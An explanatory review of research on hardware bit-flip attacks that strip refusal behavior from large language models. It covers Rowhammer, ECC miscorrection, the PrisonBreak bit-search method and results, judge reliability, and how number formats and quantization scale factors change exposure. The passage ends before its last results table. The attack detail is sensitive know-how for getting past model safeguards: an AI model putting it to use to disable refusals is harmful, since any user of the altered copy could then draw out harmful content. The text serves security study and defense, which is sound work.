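# Bit-flip attacks on the safety behavior of large language models

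## What a flipped bit does to a language model's weights

A bit-flip attack changes a neural network's behavior by altering a few of the bits that store its weights, the numbers the network acquires in training. A large language model has billions of weights, which together determine the next token (a word or a piece of a word) in its reply. Memory holds each weight as a short row of zeros and ones. In a bit flip, a stored 0 becomes a 1, or a 1 becomes a 0, without any program writing the change. This can happen by accident. Zahran, Tahmasivand and colleagues (2025), in *On Jailbreaking Quantized Language Models Through Fault Injection Attacks*, name cosmic rays, electromagnetic interference and voltage faults as natural causes. These accidental flips are random faults, whereas an attacker chooses which bits to flip.

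For most of its history, research on bit-flip attacks aimed to break image classifiers. In *PRISONBREAK*, Coalson, Woo and colleagues (2024) looked for flips that would make a chat model answer harmful requests it normally refuses, without changing its other behavior. Whether a handful of flipped bits can do this to a model with billions of weights depends on how the running model uses its memory and how much flipping one bit can change a number.

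### Weights in memory

A model's weights start out in a file on disk. When a service starts, its serving program copies them into the memory of the graphics card that does the arithmetic, where they stay. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) describes that memory as effectively read-only: the card reads the weights on every pass through the network but never modifies them, and one deployment may answer millions of requests from the same loaded copy.

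The reading never lets up. A model with 70 billion weights of 16 bits each fills 140 gigabytes, and *Who Needs DRAM?* (2026), a paper on streaming weights over optical fiber, points out that the processor has to go through all 140 for every token it generates. A reply of 500 tokens therefore uses a corrupted weight about 500 times. (Mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for any given token, are a partial exception. A flip in an idle part does nothing until the model next calls on that part.)

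Ordinary operation never rewrites the weights, so a wrong value stays until someone reloads the model. In *FATCAT*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) aimed electromagnetic pulses at small computers of the kind found in robots, and distinguished two kinds of fault. A pulse that corrupts the weights on their way into memory causes a persistent fault, which lasts until the next reload or reset. If the pulse instead corrupts a value during a single computation, the fault is transient and the next request runs normally.

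A flipped weight can affect more requests than a flip in other data in the same memory. For example, serving programs keep a cache of intermediate results for text that many requests share, such as an operator's standing instructions. Yamamoto and Matsuura (2026), in *From Token Changes to Task Failures*, report that most of the flips they made in that cache changed the output of exactly the requests that began with the shared text. A flipped weight can affect any request handled by the same copy of the model. A large service runs many copies on many machines, and a flip in one copy leaves the others unchanged.

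### Where refusals come from

A language model first learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. This pre-training gives it most of its abilities but no particular tendency to refuse requests. In safety training, developers then show the model examples of good answers, or reward it for answers that people prefer. Among other things, the model learns to refuse harmful requests with a sentence like "I cannot help with that." An operator may also place a separate filter before or after the model, but the model's own refusals depend on its weights. Safety training adjusts the same weights that the model uses for grammar and arithmetic, rather than adding a list of forbidden topics or a separate module. Changes to those weights in memory can therefore affect whether the model refuses a harmful request.

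### One number in sixteen bits

How much a flip changes a weight depends on which bit it hits. Many language models store their weights as float16, a number format with one sign bit, five exponent bits and ten mantissa bits. The sign bit determines whether the number is positive or negative. The mantissa bits hold the number's digits as a value between 1 and 2, and the exponent bits set the power of two that multiplies this value.

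Coalson and colleagues use the weight −0.1094 as their example. In float16 this is −1.75 × 2⁻⁴, and its bits are 1 for the sign, 01011 for the exponent and 1100000000 for the mantissa. (The exponent field reads 11, and the format subtracts 15 to get −4.) Here is what some single flips do to it:

| Flipped bit | New value |
|---|---|
| None | −1.75 × 2⁻⁴, or −0.1094 |
| Last mantissa bit | about 0.00006 away from the original |
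| Third mantissa bit | −1.875 × 2⁻⁴, or −0.1172 |
| Last exponent bit | −1.75 × 2⁻⁵, or −0.0547 |
| Sign bit | +1.75 × 2⁻⁴, or +0.1094 |
| Top exponent bit | −1.75 × 2¹², or −7168 |

The last row matters most. Flipping the top exponent bit from 0 to 1 adds 16 to the exponent, which makes the weight 65,536 times larger. The same bit could be flipped this way in nearly all the weights of a typical language model, because they are smaller than 2 in size and float16 stores every such number with a top exponent bit of 0. The odds of such a large change differ in other formats, because bfloat16 uses more of its bits for the exponent and integer weights have no exponent of their own.

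When all the exponent bits are 1, the pattern represents infinity or "not a number" instead of an ordinary number. *Groundhog Bit-Flip Attack* (2026) gives about 3.1 × 10³⁸ as the result of flipping the highest exponent bit of 1.5 in the 32-bit format, but that flip sets every exponent bit to 1, so the result is "not a number". This is a bad outcome for an attacker who wants to stay unnoticed, because any sum that includes it also becomes "not a number", and the model's output soon turns into nonsense.

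The network multiplies each weight by an incoming value and adds the product to many others, so a shift from −0.1094 to −0.1172 will usually have a negligible effect on the total. A weight of −7168 may dominate the total if the incoming value is not close to zero. Even then, the disturbance may not affect which token the model chooses. Yamamoto and Matsuura describe this choice for a model that always picks the most likely token. Its text changes only where the disturbance reverses the order of the top two candidates, which tends to happen where they were nearly tied. But every later token depends on the earlier ones, so a single reversal can make the rest of the answer very different.

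### Making a bit flip on purpose

Rowhammer, first described in 2014, is the best-known way to flip bits using software alone. Main memory stores each bit as an electric charge in a cell, and the cells are arranged in rows. The charge leaks, so the hardware refreshes every row at short intervals, 64 milliseconds in the memory of that time. Each access to a row changes the voltage on the wire along it. Mutlu and Kim (2019), in *RowHammer*, explain that if a program accesses one row often enough, some cells in the neighboring rows leak much faster than they should, and a cell that loses too much charge before its next refresh returns the wrong bit. A program can therefore corrupt data it never accesses by repeatedly accessing its own memory in a neighboring row, even if it only reads that memory.

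Rowhammer's discoverers tested 129 memory modules, made between 2008 and 2014 by three large manufacturers, and found the fault in 110 of them, including every module from 2012 and 2013. More recent work has extended Rowhammer to the memory of graphics cards. A cell that has flipped once under hammering will very likely flip again, which makes planned attacks possible. But an attacker can only change bits stored in these weak cells, and each cell has to flip in the direction the attack needs, either from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0.

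Other methods need physical access. Horvath and colleagues held a coil over the chip, and laser light and supply voltage disturbances can also cause faults.

### What error-correcting codes catch

Server memory usually has some protection against flips from an error-correcting code (ECC). The common kind adds 8 check bits to every 64 bits of data, as *Using ECC DRAM to Adaptively Increase Memory Capacity* (2017) describes, and the hardware checks the data against these bits at each read. The code can correct one wrong bit in a word and detect two.

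The check bits ensure that any two valid patterns of data and check bits differ in at least four places. After one flip, the stored pattern differs from the original by one bit and from any other valid pattern by at least three, so the hardware can safely restore the original. After two flips, it may be as close to another valid pattern as to the original, so the hardware can't safely repair it and reports an error, which normally stops the program. Three flips can leave the stored pattern one bit away from the wrong valid pattern, and the hardware then changes that fourth bit. *Cerberus* (2026), a paper on memory protection, classifies this as a miscorrection, in which the decoder reports success but returns the wrong word.

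How well ECC protects memory therefore depends on how often three flips fall in one word. *Uncovering In-DRAM RowHammer Protection Mechanisms* (2021) reports tests on 45 modules of DDR4, the main memory standard of the time. Most of the affected 8-byte words had a single flip, which ECC repairs, but many had at least three and some had as many as seven. An attacker also has to produce three flips in a word without leaving it at two, which would crash the machine. *ECCploit* (2018), by the Amsterdam security group VUSec, showed that this can be done on an older generation of server memory. VUSec still advised people to keep ECC on because it slows attacks even when it cannot stop them.

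The common error-correcting code (ECC) corrects one flipped bit, detects two, and may miscorrect three or more, but some products fall short of this. *ECC.fail* (Kamadan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) worked out the code in two generations of Intel servers and found that two flips were often enough to trigger a wrong correction. The workstation graphics cards examined in *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) appear to follow the usual rule. ECC is therefore a good reason to expect an attack to be harder and noisier, but it does not rule one out.

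### The 2019 attack on image classifiers

An attacker who can flip bits must still choose which ones to flip. *Bit-Flip Attack* (Rakin, He and Fan, 2019) describes the method for choosing them that later work builds on. The attack targets image classifiers, which assign a picture to one of a fixed set of categories, and aims to destroy their accuracy with as few flips as possible.

They deliberately attacked quantized networks, which are harder to break than networks with floating-point weights. In a floating-point classifier, they found that flipping the top exponent bit of one randomly chosen weight was enough to break the network, because the flip can make the weight enormous, as in the −7168 example. Quantized networks store weights as small integers with a shared scale factor, so no single flip can push a weight outside a fixed range. A hundred random flips in a quantized ResNet-18,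 a standard classifier, lowered its accuracy by less than one percentage point.

Their method, progressive bit search, assumes a white-box attacker, one who knows the network's architecture and its weights. If B stands for the original bits, B̂ for the altered ones, x for a batch of sample images and t for the answers that the intact network gives to them, the search tries to maximize

L(f(x; B̂), t) − L(f(x; B), t)

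while B̂ and B differ in no more than a set number of places. Here f is the network and L its error. Trying every combination among tens of millions of bits is out of the question, so the search goes one flip at a time. It first computes gradients, which estimate how strongly the error would respond to each bit. In every layer it then flips the most promising bit on trial, measures the error, and puts the bit back. The layer in which the error rose most gets its flip for good. The search repeats all of this on the network as it now stands, because each flip changes which bit is the best to take next.

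Flipping 13 of ResNet-18's 93 million bits cut its accuracy from 69.8% to 0.1%, the level of random guessing on a test with a thousand categories. ResNet-50, a larger network, needed 11 flips. Rakin and colleagues suggest that errors grow as they pass from layer to layer. Their experiment on another classifier, VGG16, is consistent with this: 20 flips in the first layer cut accuracy to about 10%, also the level of guessing, while 20 in the last layer left it at 84.6%. They add that the explanation may be too simple for other designs, and the flips chosen in the ResNets were spread fairly evenly across the layers.

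The comparison between 13 chosen flips and 100 random ones is the paper's most useful result for judging later claims. A network can tolerate many random flips and still fail when a few particular bits are changed, so its tolerance of random faults is little evidence that it would withstand an attack. The paper proposes Rowhammer as a way to carry out the flips, but its own contribution is the search for which bits to flip. *DeepHammer* (2020) tied the search more closely to Rowhammer by skipping every bit for which the victim's memory had no suitable weak cell.

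### Removing refusals and keeping the rest

Destroying a classifier is relatively easy because a network can be wrong in countless ways. Removing refusals involves two conflicting goals. The model has to answer harmful requests and keep its utility, meaning its ability to do ordinary tasks, which researchers usually measure as accuracy on benchmarks. A flip that turns a weight into −7168 may well achieve the first goal by damaging the model's utility. There are also more weights to search. Coalson and colleagues worked on models with 1.5 to 70 billion weights, while the largest network in earlier attacks had 87 million.

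The search also needs a new definition of success, because increasing the model's error is no longer enough. Coalson and colleagues scored candidate flips on whether the altered model went on to give a complete answer. They found that when they looked only for flips that made the model begin its reply with agreement, some altered models took the agreement back a sentence later, and others repeated the opening over and over. Among the candidates, they preferred flips that did the least harm to the model's general ability to write.

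*Has the Two-Decade-Old Prophecy Come True?* (Yan, Lu and colleagues, 2025) shows why the second condition matters. It reports that a single flip can make a language model produce malicious text, and that the flips selected for this purpose got past the model's safeguards in 91.2% of samples. But models with those flips had an average accuracy of 0.052, compared with 0.573 for models with randomly placed flips. A model with such low accuracy has lost nearly all its abilities, including its ability to refuse, so its malicious output is poor evidence that an attacker can remove refusals and keep the model working.

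A bit-flip attack changes a model's weights, unlike the most common way of getting past refusals, which is a malicious prompt worded so that the model fails to refuse it. Such a prompt works only for the person who types it. After a successful bit-flip attack, the model will answer even a plainly worded harmful request from any user of that copy, including people who had no part in the attack.

Fine-tuning is closer to a bit-flip attack because it changes the weights. Training the model a little further on a small set of harmful examples weakens its refusals. This changes up to billions of weights slightly, whereas a bit-flip attack changes a few, some of them by a large amount. Fine-tuning also requires either permission to train the model or one's own copy of it. Horvath and colleagues acknowledge that someone who only wants a downloadable model without refusals can run an altered copy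 at home and doesn't need hardware faults. Flipping bits makes sense when the model runs on somebody else's machine, or when it controls something the attacker cares about, such as a robot arm.

Horvath and colleagues treat swapping or editing a weight file as a different and simpler attack than flipping bits in memory, and they assume a device that protects its files against it. Yan and colleagues distinguish the two less clearly. They write of flipping bits in the model file, and their results include flips in the file's header, after which accuracy was zero. A program uses the header when it loads the file, so at least those tests seem to have altered a file on disk instead of a model already running. An operator can detect a swapped or edited file by comparing it with the published original before loading, but this check can't detect a bit that later flips in memory, because the file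 stays the same.

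## Judging the claim that 5 to 25 flips remove refusal

Coalson and colleagues call their attack PrisonBreak. The first version of their paper, from December 2024, covered eight open models, and the October 2025 revision covers ten. They claim that flipping 5 to 25 bits makes each model answer most of the harmful requests in a standard test, while the model loses little of its ordinary ability. The claim depends heavily on how they scored harmfulness and ordinary ability, which are both harder to measure than the number of flips.

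### How the search chooses a bit

The attacker searches for bits to flip on a private copy of the model before attacking the machine that runs the victim's copy. As in the 2019 attack on image classifiers, the attacker flips one bit, recalculates, and looks for the next, but the search has a different goal.

The search needs examples of what the model would write if it did not refuse. Coalson and colleagues collected harmful requests from public test sets and had an open model without safety training answer them. Each of their 41 examples pairs a request with an answer that agrees to help and then gives harmful content. The search looks for flips that make the victim model more likely to produce these answers.

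The full answers are meant to prevent the repetition and late refusals that came from rewarding only an agreeable opening such as "Sure, here is". A flip that makes "Sure" the most probable token everywhere gets a perfect score on the opening, even though the model can no longer write anything else. A flip that affects only the opening gets the same score but leaves the rest of the model's training in place, so the model still refuses after the opening.

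Scoring the whole answer removes both loopholes but creates a smaller problem. A long answer has many more tokens of content than of agreement, but the model is unlikely to produce the content unless it first agrees. The score therefore gives early tokens more weight. In an answer of m tokens, the k-th token has weight e^(−(k−1)/(m−1)), which falls from 1 for the first token to about 0.37 for the last.

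As in the 2019 attack, the search uses gradients to shortlist flips in each layer, then tests them before choosing one. Testing matters because a gradient predicts the effect of a small change, but flipping an exponent bit makes a large one.

The search accepts the flip that most helps the attack only if it largely preserves the model's ordinary behavior. Coalson and colleagues recorded the intact model's answers to 100 everyday prompts. If a flip makes those answers noticeably less probable, the search rejects it and tries the next candidate. It always compares against the original model, so small losses can't accumulate unnoticed over 25 flips.

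Coalson and colleagues estimated that finding 25 bits to flip in the 7-billion-weight version of Llama 2, a chat model from Meta, would take about 177 days on one graphics card. They cut this to about 9 days, mainly by trying an average of one bit per shortlisted weight instead of all sixteen.

### Why the best single flips may not work together

Coalson and colleagues found that ranking all the bits once and flipping the top 25, though much faster, is poorly suited to removing refusals because every flip changes which weights matter next. They call this the onion effect.

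A ranking of bits made on the intact model can become wrong after the first flip. Suppose two weights feed the same sum, and the model stops refusing once that sum passes a certain level. Flipping a bit in either weight is enough, so both bits rank near the top. After the first flip, the second adds nothing useful and may push the sum so far that the output turns into nonsense. A bit that has no effect in the intact model may also become useful once an earlier flip has changed the values that reach it. Two flips that each do little harm to ordinary answers can do a lot of harm together, which is a reason to repeat the test of ordinary behavior before accepting each flip.

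### Results with freely chosen bits

The ten models have between 1.5 billion and 70 billion weights and come from five families: Vicuna, Llama 2, Llama 3, Tulu 3 and Qwen2. Coalson and colleagues tested each model on 159 requests from *HarmBench* (2024), a public benchmark for comparing attacks on refusals. In the main experiment, the search could choose any bit in the layers it examined, and the chosen bits were then changed in software. The results therefore show how many flips are enough for an attacker who can flip any of these bits. An attacker has fewer bits to choose from in real memory, but the revised paper also reports success rates of 69% to 91% for five models with flips made on an actual graphics card.

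On average, attack success rose from 9.1% to 89.6% with 18 flips, and accuracy on ordinary tasks fell by 2.3 percentage points. The lowest success rate for any of the ten models was 80.5%.

An adapted version of the older bit-flip attack reached a 67.3% success rate and lowered accuracy by 15.5 points. It used the same shortcuts as PrisonBreak but had no full example answers, no extra weight on early tokens and no test of ordinary behavior, so the difference between the two attacks fairly measures the combined effect of those additions. In the December 2024 version of the paper, the older method did better on one model, Llama 3 8B, with 89.3% against PrisonBreak's 86.8%. But it lowered that model's accuracy by 12 points, while PrisonBreak caused no measurable loss.

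These are the results for the eight models in that first version:

| Model | Flips | Attack success before | Attack success after | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B v1.3 | 5 | 11.9% | 94.3% | −1.3 |
| Vicuna 7B v1.5 | 12 | 18.2% | 93.1% | −2.5 |
| Vicuna 13B v1.5 | 20 | 10.7% | 90.6% | −4.1 |
| Llama 2 7B | 25 | 1.3% | 86.8% | −1.9 |
| Llama 2 13B | 18 | 3.1% | 85.5% | −4.2 |
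| Llama 3 8B | 20 | 6.3% | 86.8% | +0.1 |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 25 | 9.4% | 80.5% | −4.1 |
| Qwen2 7B | 25 | 13.8% | 93.1% | −1.0 |

Llama 2 7B is a good case to follow closely because the intact model answered only 2 of the 159 requests. It answered 100 (62.9%) after 10 flips and 138 (86.8%) after 25. The rise was uneven, with a jump at the sixth flip and only about 5 percentage points added by the last five.

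A model with 7 billion weights of 16 bits each has 112 billion weight bits, so 25 flips change only about 2 in every 10 billion. Dangerous bits may be more common than that fraction suggests, because the search stops once it finds one set that works. When Coalson and colleagues limited the search to the kinds of flips their graphics card could produce, it still found sets that worked, so guarding one known set of 25 bits would leave others exposed.

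With only 159 requests, a result like 86.8% has a margin of error of about 5 points either way. Small differences between rows of the table could therefore be due to chance, but the rise from 2 answers to 138 is far too large for that.

The first version of the paper also compares PrisonBreak with attacks that don't flip bits. One of them, Ortho, removes refusals by editing between 0.7 and 3.8 billion weights. On the same eight models, Ortho had an average success rate of 77.5% and lowered accuracy by 0.3 points, while PrisonBreak averaged 88.8% and lowered accuracy by 2.4 points. A model can evidently lose most of its refusals with almost no loss of accuracy. PrisonBreak may lower accuracy more because it makes a few large changes instead of many small ones. An attack that adds one optimized string of characters to every prompt had an average success rate of 50.6%.

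### Models whose weights the attacker has not seen

PrisonBreak normally assumes a white-box attacker. To test how much the attack depends on having the target's exact weights, Coalson and colleagues searched for bits to flip in one model, then flipped the bits at the same locations in another.

Reusing bits found in one model to attack another worked best between two training stages of the same model. The bits came from a version of Tulu 3 8B that had learned only from example answers. Flipping them in the finished model, which had gone through further safety training, made it answer 70.4% of the harmful requests. Flipping bits found in Vicuna 7B v1.5 made Llama 2 7B answer 49.1%. These two models have different developers but share the same pre-training.

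The flips hardly transferred between more distant pairs. After the flips, the targets answered 19.5% of the 159 requests (from Vicuna 7B v1.3 to v1.5) and 16.4% (from Qwen2 1.5B to Qwen2 7B). The unaltered targets already answered 18.2% and 13.8%, so the flips added only two answers in the first case and four in the second. Llama 2 7B, by contrast, went from 2 answers to 78.

This pattern is expected given how models are trained. Fine-tuning usually changes each weight only slightly, so the weight at a given location has nearly the same value and role in two models built on the same base. Models pre-trained separately have different weights, and there is no reason for the same location to play the same role in both. The two Qwen2 models also differ in size, so a location in one may have no real counterpart in the other.

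A company that fine-tunes a public model and keeps the result secret may therefore get less protection than it expects, because an attacker can search for bits to flip on the public model or on another model derived from it. The attacker has no closely related model to search if the company pre-trains its own model and releases no version of it. But this evidence comes from only four pairs, so 70.4% and 49.1% are better read as examples than as rates to expect elsewhere.

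### Scoring harmful answers

An attack success rate depends on a judge, and the simplest judge is a list of keywords. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) describes one such rule, which counts an answer as a refusal if it contains a phrase from a fixed list or has fewer than 50 characters, and as a success otherwise. Because this rule has known defects, the paper reports the rule's results only for comparison with another judge.

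Keyword scoring is especially risky for bit-flip attacks because it counts any answer without a refusal phrase as a success, and a broken model doesn't refuse. An attack that destroyed the model completely could score close to 100%, since even a long answer that only repeats "sure" would count. Keyword scoring also accepts answers that only rephrase the request, which *GuidedBench* (2025) lists as a common source of misjudgment.

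The keyword rule would also count some harmful answers as refusals, such as those described in *CourtGuard* (2026), which begin with a refusal and then give the harmful instructions. In *PandaGuard* (2025), however, a keyword judge gave consistently higher success rates than three language models that judged the same answers. Its agreement with them, measured by Cohen's kappa, was between 0.07 and 0.13, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

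Coalson and colleagues used a better method, HarmBench's own classifier, which is a language model fine-tuned to read a request and an answer and output "yes" or "no". According to *CourtGuard*, HarmBench counts an attack as successful only if the answer contains an unambiguous instance of the harmful behavior, so general discussion of the subject doesn't count.

The classifier still makes mistakes. *Activation Approximations Can Incur Safety Vulnerabilities Even in Aligned LLMs* (2025) gives an example in which the classifier labeled a harmless answer as harmful after an attack had hidden the request in a word puzzle. PrisonBreak sends its requests in plain wording, so this error shouldn't arise there. But Coalson and colleagues acknowledge that the classifier also labels some nonsensical answers as harmful, which matters more here.

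*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared the classifier with the majority vote of three people on 596 answers. The majority agreed with 83.5% of the classifier's "harmful" labels, and the classifier caught 97.4% of the answers that the majority considered harmful. These figures imply that about 270 answers were harmful and 326 were harmless, and that the classifier wrongly flagged about 52 of the harmless ones, or 16%.

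Gao's suggested correction, multiplying a reported success rate by the 83.5%, doesn't suit Llama 2 7B, where it would reduce 86.8% to about 72%. More than half of the answers in Gao's set were harmless, so the classifier had many chances to flag one by mistake. It has few when a model answers nearly every harmful request. If 138 of the 159 answers really were harmful, then with the error rates above the classifier would catch about 134 of them and wrongly flag about 3 of the other 21. The total would be 137, close to the true 138, because the two kinds of error almost cancel.

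That calculation assumes the classifier's error rates stay the same for a model with altered weights, and they may not. The rates were measured on a general collection of human-labeled answers from many models, but an altered model may produce more garbled or repetitive text, on which the classifier is known to make mistakes. Checking the assumption would require labeling a sample of the altered models' answers by hand.

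Zahran and colleagues ran their own bit-flip attack and scored the same answers with three automated judges. After nine flips in Llama 3.2 3B, the success rate was 65.4% according to the HarmBench classifier, 74.2% according to Llama Guard 3 and 57.9% according to Walled Guard-C. The judges disagreed more about a copy of Llama 3 8B that had no flipped bits but stored its weights in a smaller number format. Walled Guard-C labeled 59.7% of that copy's answers as harmful, while the other two labeled less than 4% as harmful. A success rate is hard to interpret without the name of the judge and the same judge's score for the unaltered model.

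### What a loss of 2.3 points may conceal

Coalson and colleagues measured utility with tinyBenchmarks, which are shortened versions of popular tests. Polo, Weber and colleagues (2024) report in *tinyBenchmarks* that 100 well-chosen questions are enough to estimate a model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test with about 14,000 questions. This saves a lot of computing, especially when testing many altered models.

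A short test is less reliable for measuring small differences. In *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?*, Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2025) checked how often short tests rank two models in the same order as the full test. For models two points apart on MMLU-Pro, a related test, they recommend at least 500 randomly chosen questions to get the same order at least 80% of the time. This recommendation doesn't carry over directly to PrisonBreak, because Yauney and colleagues compared different models on one benchmark, while Coalson and colleagues compared each model with its own altered copy. Coalson and colleagues also averaged six tests over ten models, which should even out much of the noise.

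The individual results are noisy. Llama 3 8B gained 3.2 points on WinoGrande, a test of sentence understanding, after 20 bit flips. The flips are unlikely to have improved the model, so a change of two or three points on a single test probably means very little. The averages over all ten models are more trustworthy, and they fell on all six tests.

The average loss was 0.8 points on MMLU but 5.6 on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. Llama 2 13B lost 12.0 points on GSM8K and Qwen2 1.5B lost 11.4. Coalson and colleagues suggest that the everyday prompts in their search included too few problems of this kind for the search to preserve the ability to solve them. The test format may also matter. GSM8K requires the model to write out a solution, in which one wrong step can ruin the result, while the other five tests are multiple choice. A model may still pick the right option after its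 writing has become worse.

Coalson and colleagues repeated the attack on Llama 2 7B with looser and tighter limits on how much a flip could disturb ordinary answers. Attack success stayed about the same, and average accuracy stayed between 50.3% and 52.9%. But when they read the answers, they found much more repetition under the loosest limit. They saw the same decline in quality in Vicuna 7B v1.3, regardless of accuracy.

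The loss of 2.3 points is good evidence that PrisonBreak leaves the models working, and it is much smaller than the 15.5 points lost to the older attack. It is weaker evidence that nobody would notice the change. Judging that would require testing the models on long answers, multi-step problems and the tasks the deployment handles, because users will notice a model that repeats itself or makes arithmetic errors even if its average score has barely moved.

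### Independent tests and newer models

Zahran and colleagues came closest to an independent replication. They reused PrisonBreak's scoring of full harmful answers but wrote their own search. They guided the search with examples from AdvBench and tested the result on requests from a different collection, HarmBench. In models with float16 weights, 25 flips raised attack success from 13.2% to 86.8% for Llama 3.2 3B, from 4.4% to 79.2% for Llama 3 8B, and from 5.7% to 91.8% for Microsoft's Phi-4-mini, released in 2025.

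Llama 3 8B appears in both papers. After 20 flips, Zahran and colleagues measured a success rate of 80.5% and Coalson and colleagues 86.8%, which is close given the number of requests and the different searches. Success again rose unevenly. The first five flips had no visible effect on the number of harmful answers, ten flips brought success to 13.2%, and fifteen to 69.8%. Someone who tested only five flips might have concluded that the model was resistant.

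Zahran and colleagues also repeated their search with four different sets of 32 guiding examples. The best result within 25 flips varied by 8.2 points for Llama 3.2 3B and by 20.1 points for Phi-4-mini. A published success rate is therefore the result of one search, and a low rate may mean only that the search used unhelpful examples.

Their paper supports the claim that about 25 flips can remove most refusals. It doesn't test the claim about utility, because they ran no benchmarks of ordinary ability on the altered models. *SilentStriker* (2025) fills part of that gap by comparing several attacks, including PrisonBreak, on Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 8B, another 2025 model. Qwen3 8B still solved about 70% of the GSM8K problems after PrisonBreak, but none after GenBFA, a different bit-flip attack. The comparison measured accuracy and fluency but not refusals, so outside the original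 paper, the evidence for lost refusals and the evidence for preserved ability come from separate experiments.

*Targeted Bit-Flip Attacks on LLM-Based Agents* (2026) includes a newer model, a version of Qwen3 4B from July 2025, but the flips were meant to change what an agent does, not whether it refuses. For refusals, neither Coalson and colleagues nor Zahran and colleagues tested a model released in 2026, one with more than 70 billion weights, or a mixture-of-experts model. Mixture-of-experts models could need a quite different number of flips.

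## Estimating how the number format changes the risk

The models in PrisonBreak's main experiment stored their weights in float16. Many deployments use bfloat16 instead, or quantize the weights to eight or four bits to save memory. The largest change that one flip can make to a weight in each format is easy to calculate, but it is a poor predictor of how many flips an attacker needs to remove a model's refusals.

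### bfloat16

bfloat16 has one sign bit, eight exponent bits and seven mantissa bits. As in float16, the exponent bits matter most. According to *RangeGuard* (2026), a paper on error correction for neural networks, flipping the lowest one doubles or halves the number, and each higher bit squares the factor of the one below it, giving 4, 16, 256 and so on, up to 2¹²⁸ for the top bit.

The weight 0.1094, or 1.75 × 2⁻⁴, has the exponent bits 01111011 in bfloat16. Flipping the top bit turns the weight into about 3.7 × 10³⁷. The largest number bfloat16 can hold is only about nine times that, so later calculations easily overflow, and the output tends to become nonsense that any user would notice. The next exponent bit is already 1, and flipping it shrinks the weight to about 6 × 10⁻²¹, which rarely has a noticeable effect in a network with billions of weights.

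An attacker can still make a change between these extremes by flipping a lower exponent bit, one of which would multiply 0.1094 by 16. Coalson and colleagues attacked one model, Vicuna 7B v1.3, in float32, float16 and bfloat16, and their success rate was between 89.3% and 93.1% in all three.

The flips in PrisonBreak's main float16 experiment may explain why bfloat16 didn't help. Only 31.5% of them changed the top exponent bit, while 64% changed the one below it. The search tried only flips from 0 to 1, and in a weight smaller than 2, the second exponent bit is 0 only if the weight is below about 0.008. Flipping that bit multiplies the weight by 256, which still leaves it below 2. bfloat16 has an exponent bit that has the same effect on nearly all of these weights. So most of PrisonBreak's flips probably made a tiny weight moderately large, which an attacker can do in either format.

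bfloat16 does look worse in tests of accidental faults. *Not All Errors Are Equal* (2026) flipped bits in the values a language model computes while reading a prompt, and ranked formats by how well the model recovered. Quantized integers did best, followed by float16, float32 and bfloat16. That ranking concerns transient faults at places nobody chose, and the Vicuna result shows that it doesn't carry over to an attack.

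### Integers and their scale factors

INT8 stores each weight as an integer from −128 to 127, and INT4 uses integers from −8 to 7. The model recovers the weight by multiplying the integer by a scale factor shared by a group of weights. The simplest schemes choose the scale factor so that the largest weight in the group maps to the end of the range.

The top bit of an INT8 weight counts for −128, so flipping it moves the weight by 128 steps, the most any single flip can. *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of 85 becoming −43. The change is about as big as the largest weight in the group, which is about 127 steps from zero. In INT4, the largest change is 8 steps, slightly more than the largest weight.

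FP8 also uses a shared scale, but its eight bits form a small floating-point number, usually with four exponent bits and three mantissa bits when it stores weights. If the scale puts the group's largest weight at the top of the range, an exponent flip can't make another weight larger than that one.

Here is the largest change that one bit flip can make to a weight of 0.1094 in each format, assuming the largest weight in its group is 0.5. The stored values differ because the smaller formats round the weight.

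| Format | Value as stored | Value after the flip |
|---|---|---|
| float16 | 0.1094 | 7168 |
| bfloat16 | 0.1094 | 3.7 × 10³⁷ |
| FP8 | 0.1071 | 0.4286 |
| INT8 | 0.1102 | −0.3937 |
| INT4 | 0.1429 | −0.4286 |

Judging by this table, all three quantized formats should be much safer than float16, and INT4 should be about as safe as INT8.

But the limit holds only while the scale factor is intact. *From Arithmetic to Logic* (2026) points out that a flip in an integer adds or subtracts a fixed amount, whereas a flip in a scale factor can multiply the value. Groups of INT4 weights typically share a floating-point scale, as *Cruella* (2026) describes. If that scale is a float16 number smaller than 2, flipping its top exponent bit makes every weight in the group 65,536 times larger. With 32 four-bit weights and one 16-bit scale per group, one in nine stored bits belongs to a scale factor.

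Newer four-bit formats differ in how much one flip can change the weights. In MXFP4, 32 small floating-point weights share an 8-bit scale that is always a power of two (*CertiSum*, 2026). All eight bits are exponent bits, and flipping the top one changes the whole group by a factor of 2¹²⁸. NVFP4, an alternative for Nvidia hardware, uses groups of 16. Its group scale has only four exponent bits, so a flip there usually changes the group by a factor of at most 256. However, *ReSET* (2026) also lists a 32-bit global scale for NVFP4, and flipping the top exponent bit of a 32-bit number again changes it by a factor of 2¹²⁸. Nvidia's Blackwell graphics cards support both formats directly, according to *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025). Neither Coalson and colleagues nor Zahran and colleagues tested whether flips remove refusals in models stored in either format.

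Quantized models may also keep other numbers at higher precision. *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (2026) examined six image networks with 8-bit weights and 32-bit biases, which are numbers a layer adds to its results. Measured by expected squared change, a flip in a typical bias disturbed the output 65 to 12,000 times as much as a flip in a typical set of 8-bit weights. The paper concludes that quantization protects only against flips spread over all of a network's bits, so an attacker can avoid that protection by targeting the biases. These attacks were meant to destroy accuracy, as were those in *SBFA* (2025). SBFA typically needed only one flip in a language model when it could also target the parts that quantization had left in floating point.

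### Removing refusals in four formats

Zahran and colleagues tested how much quantization protects refusals. They stored Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3 8B and Phi-4-mini in float16, FP8, INT8 and INT4. The attack could flip up to 150 bits, six times PrisonBreak's maximum. Each channel, in effect one row of a weight matrix, had its own scale factor.

Because the search can't compute gradients for integers directly, Zahran and colleagues converted the quantized weights back to float16 for that step, then tried the flips on the stored integer or FP8 numbers. For every shortlisted weight, they began with the flip that moved it furthest in the useful direction and went on to smaller ones until these stopped helping. They simulated all the flips in software and changed only weights. (Horvath and colleagues did simulate faults in scale factors.)

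These are the success rates according to the HarmBench classifier:

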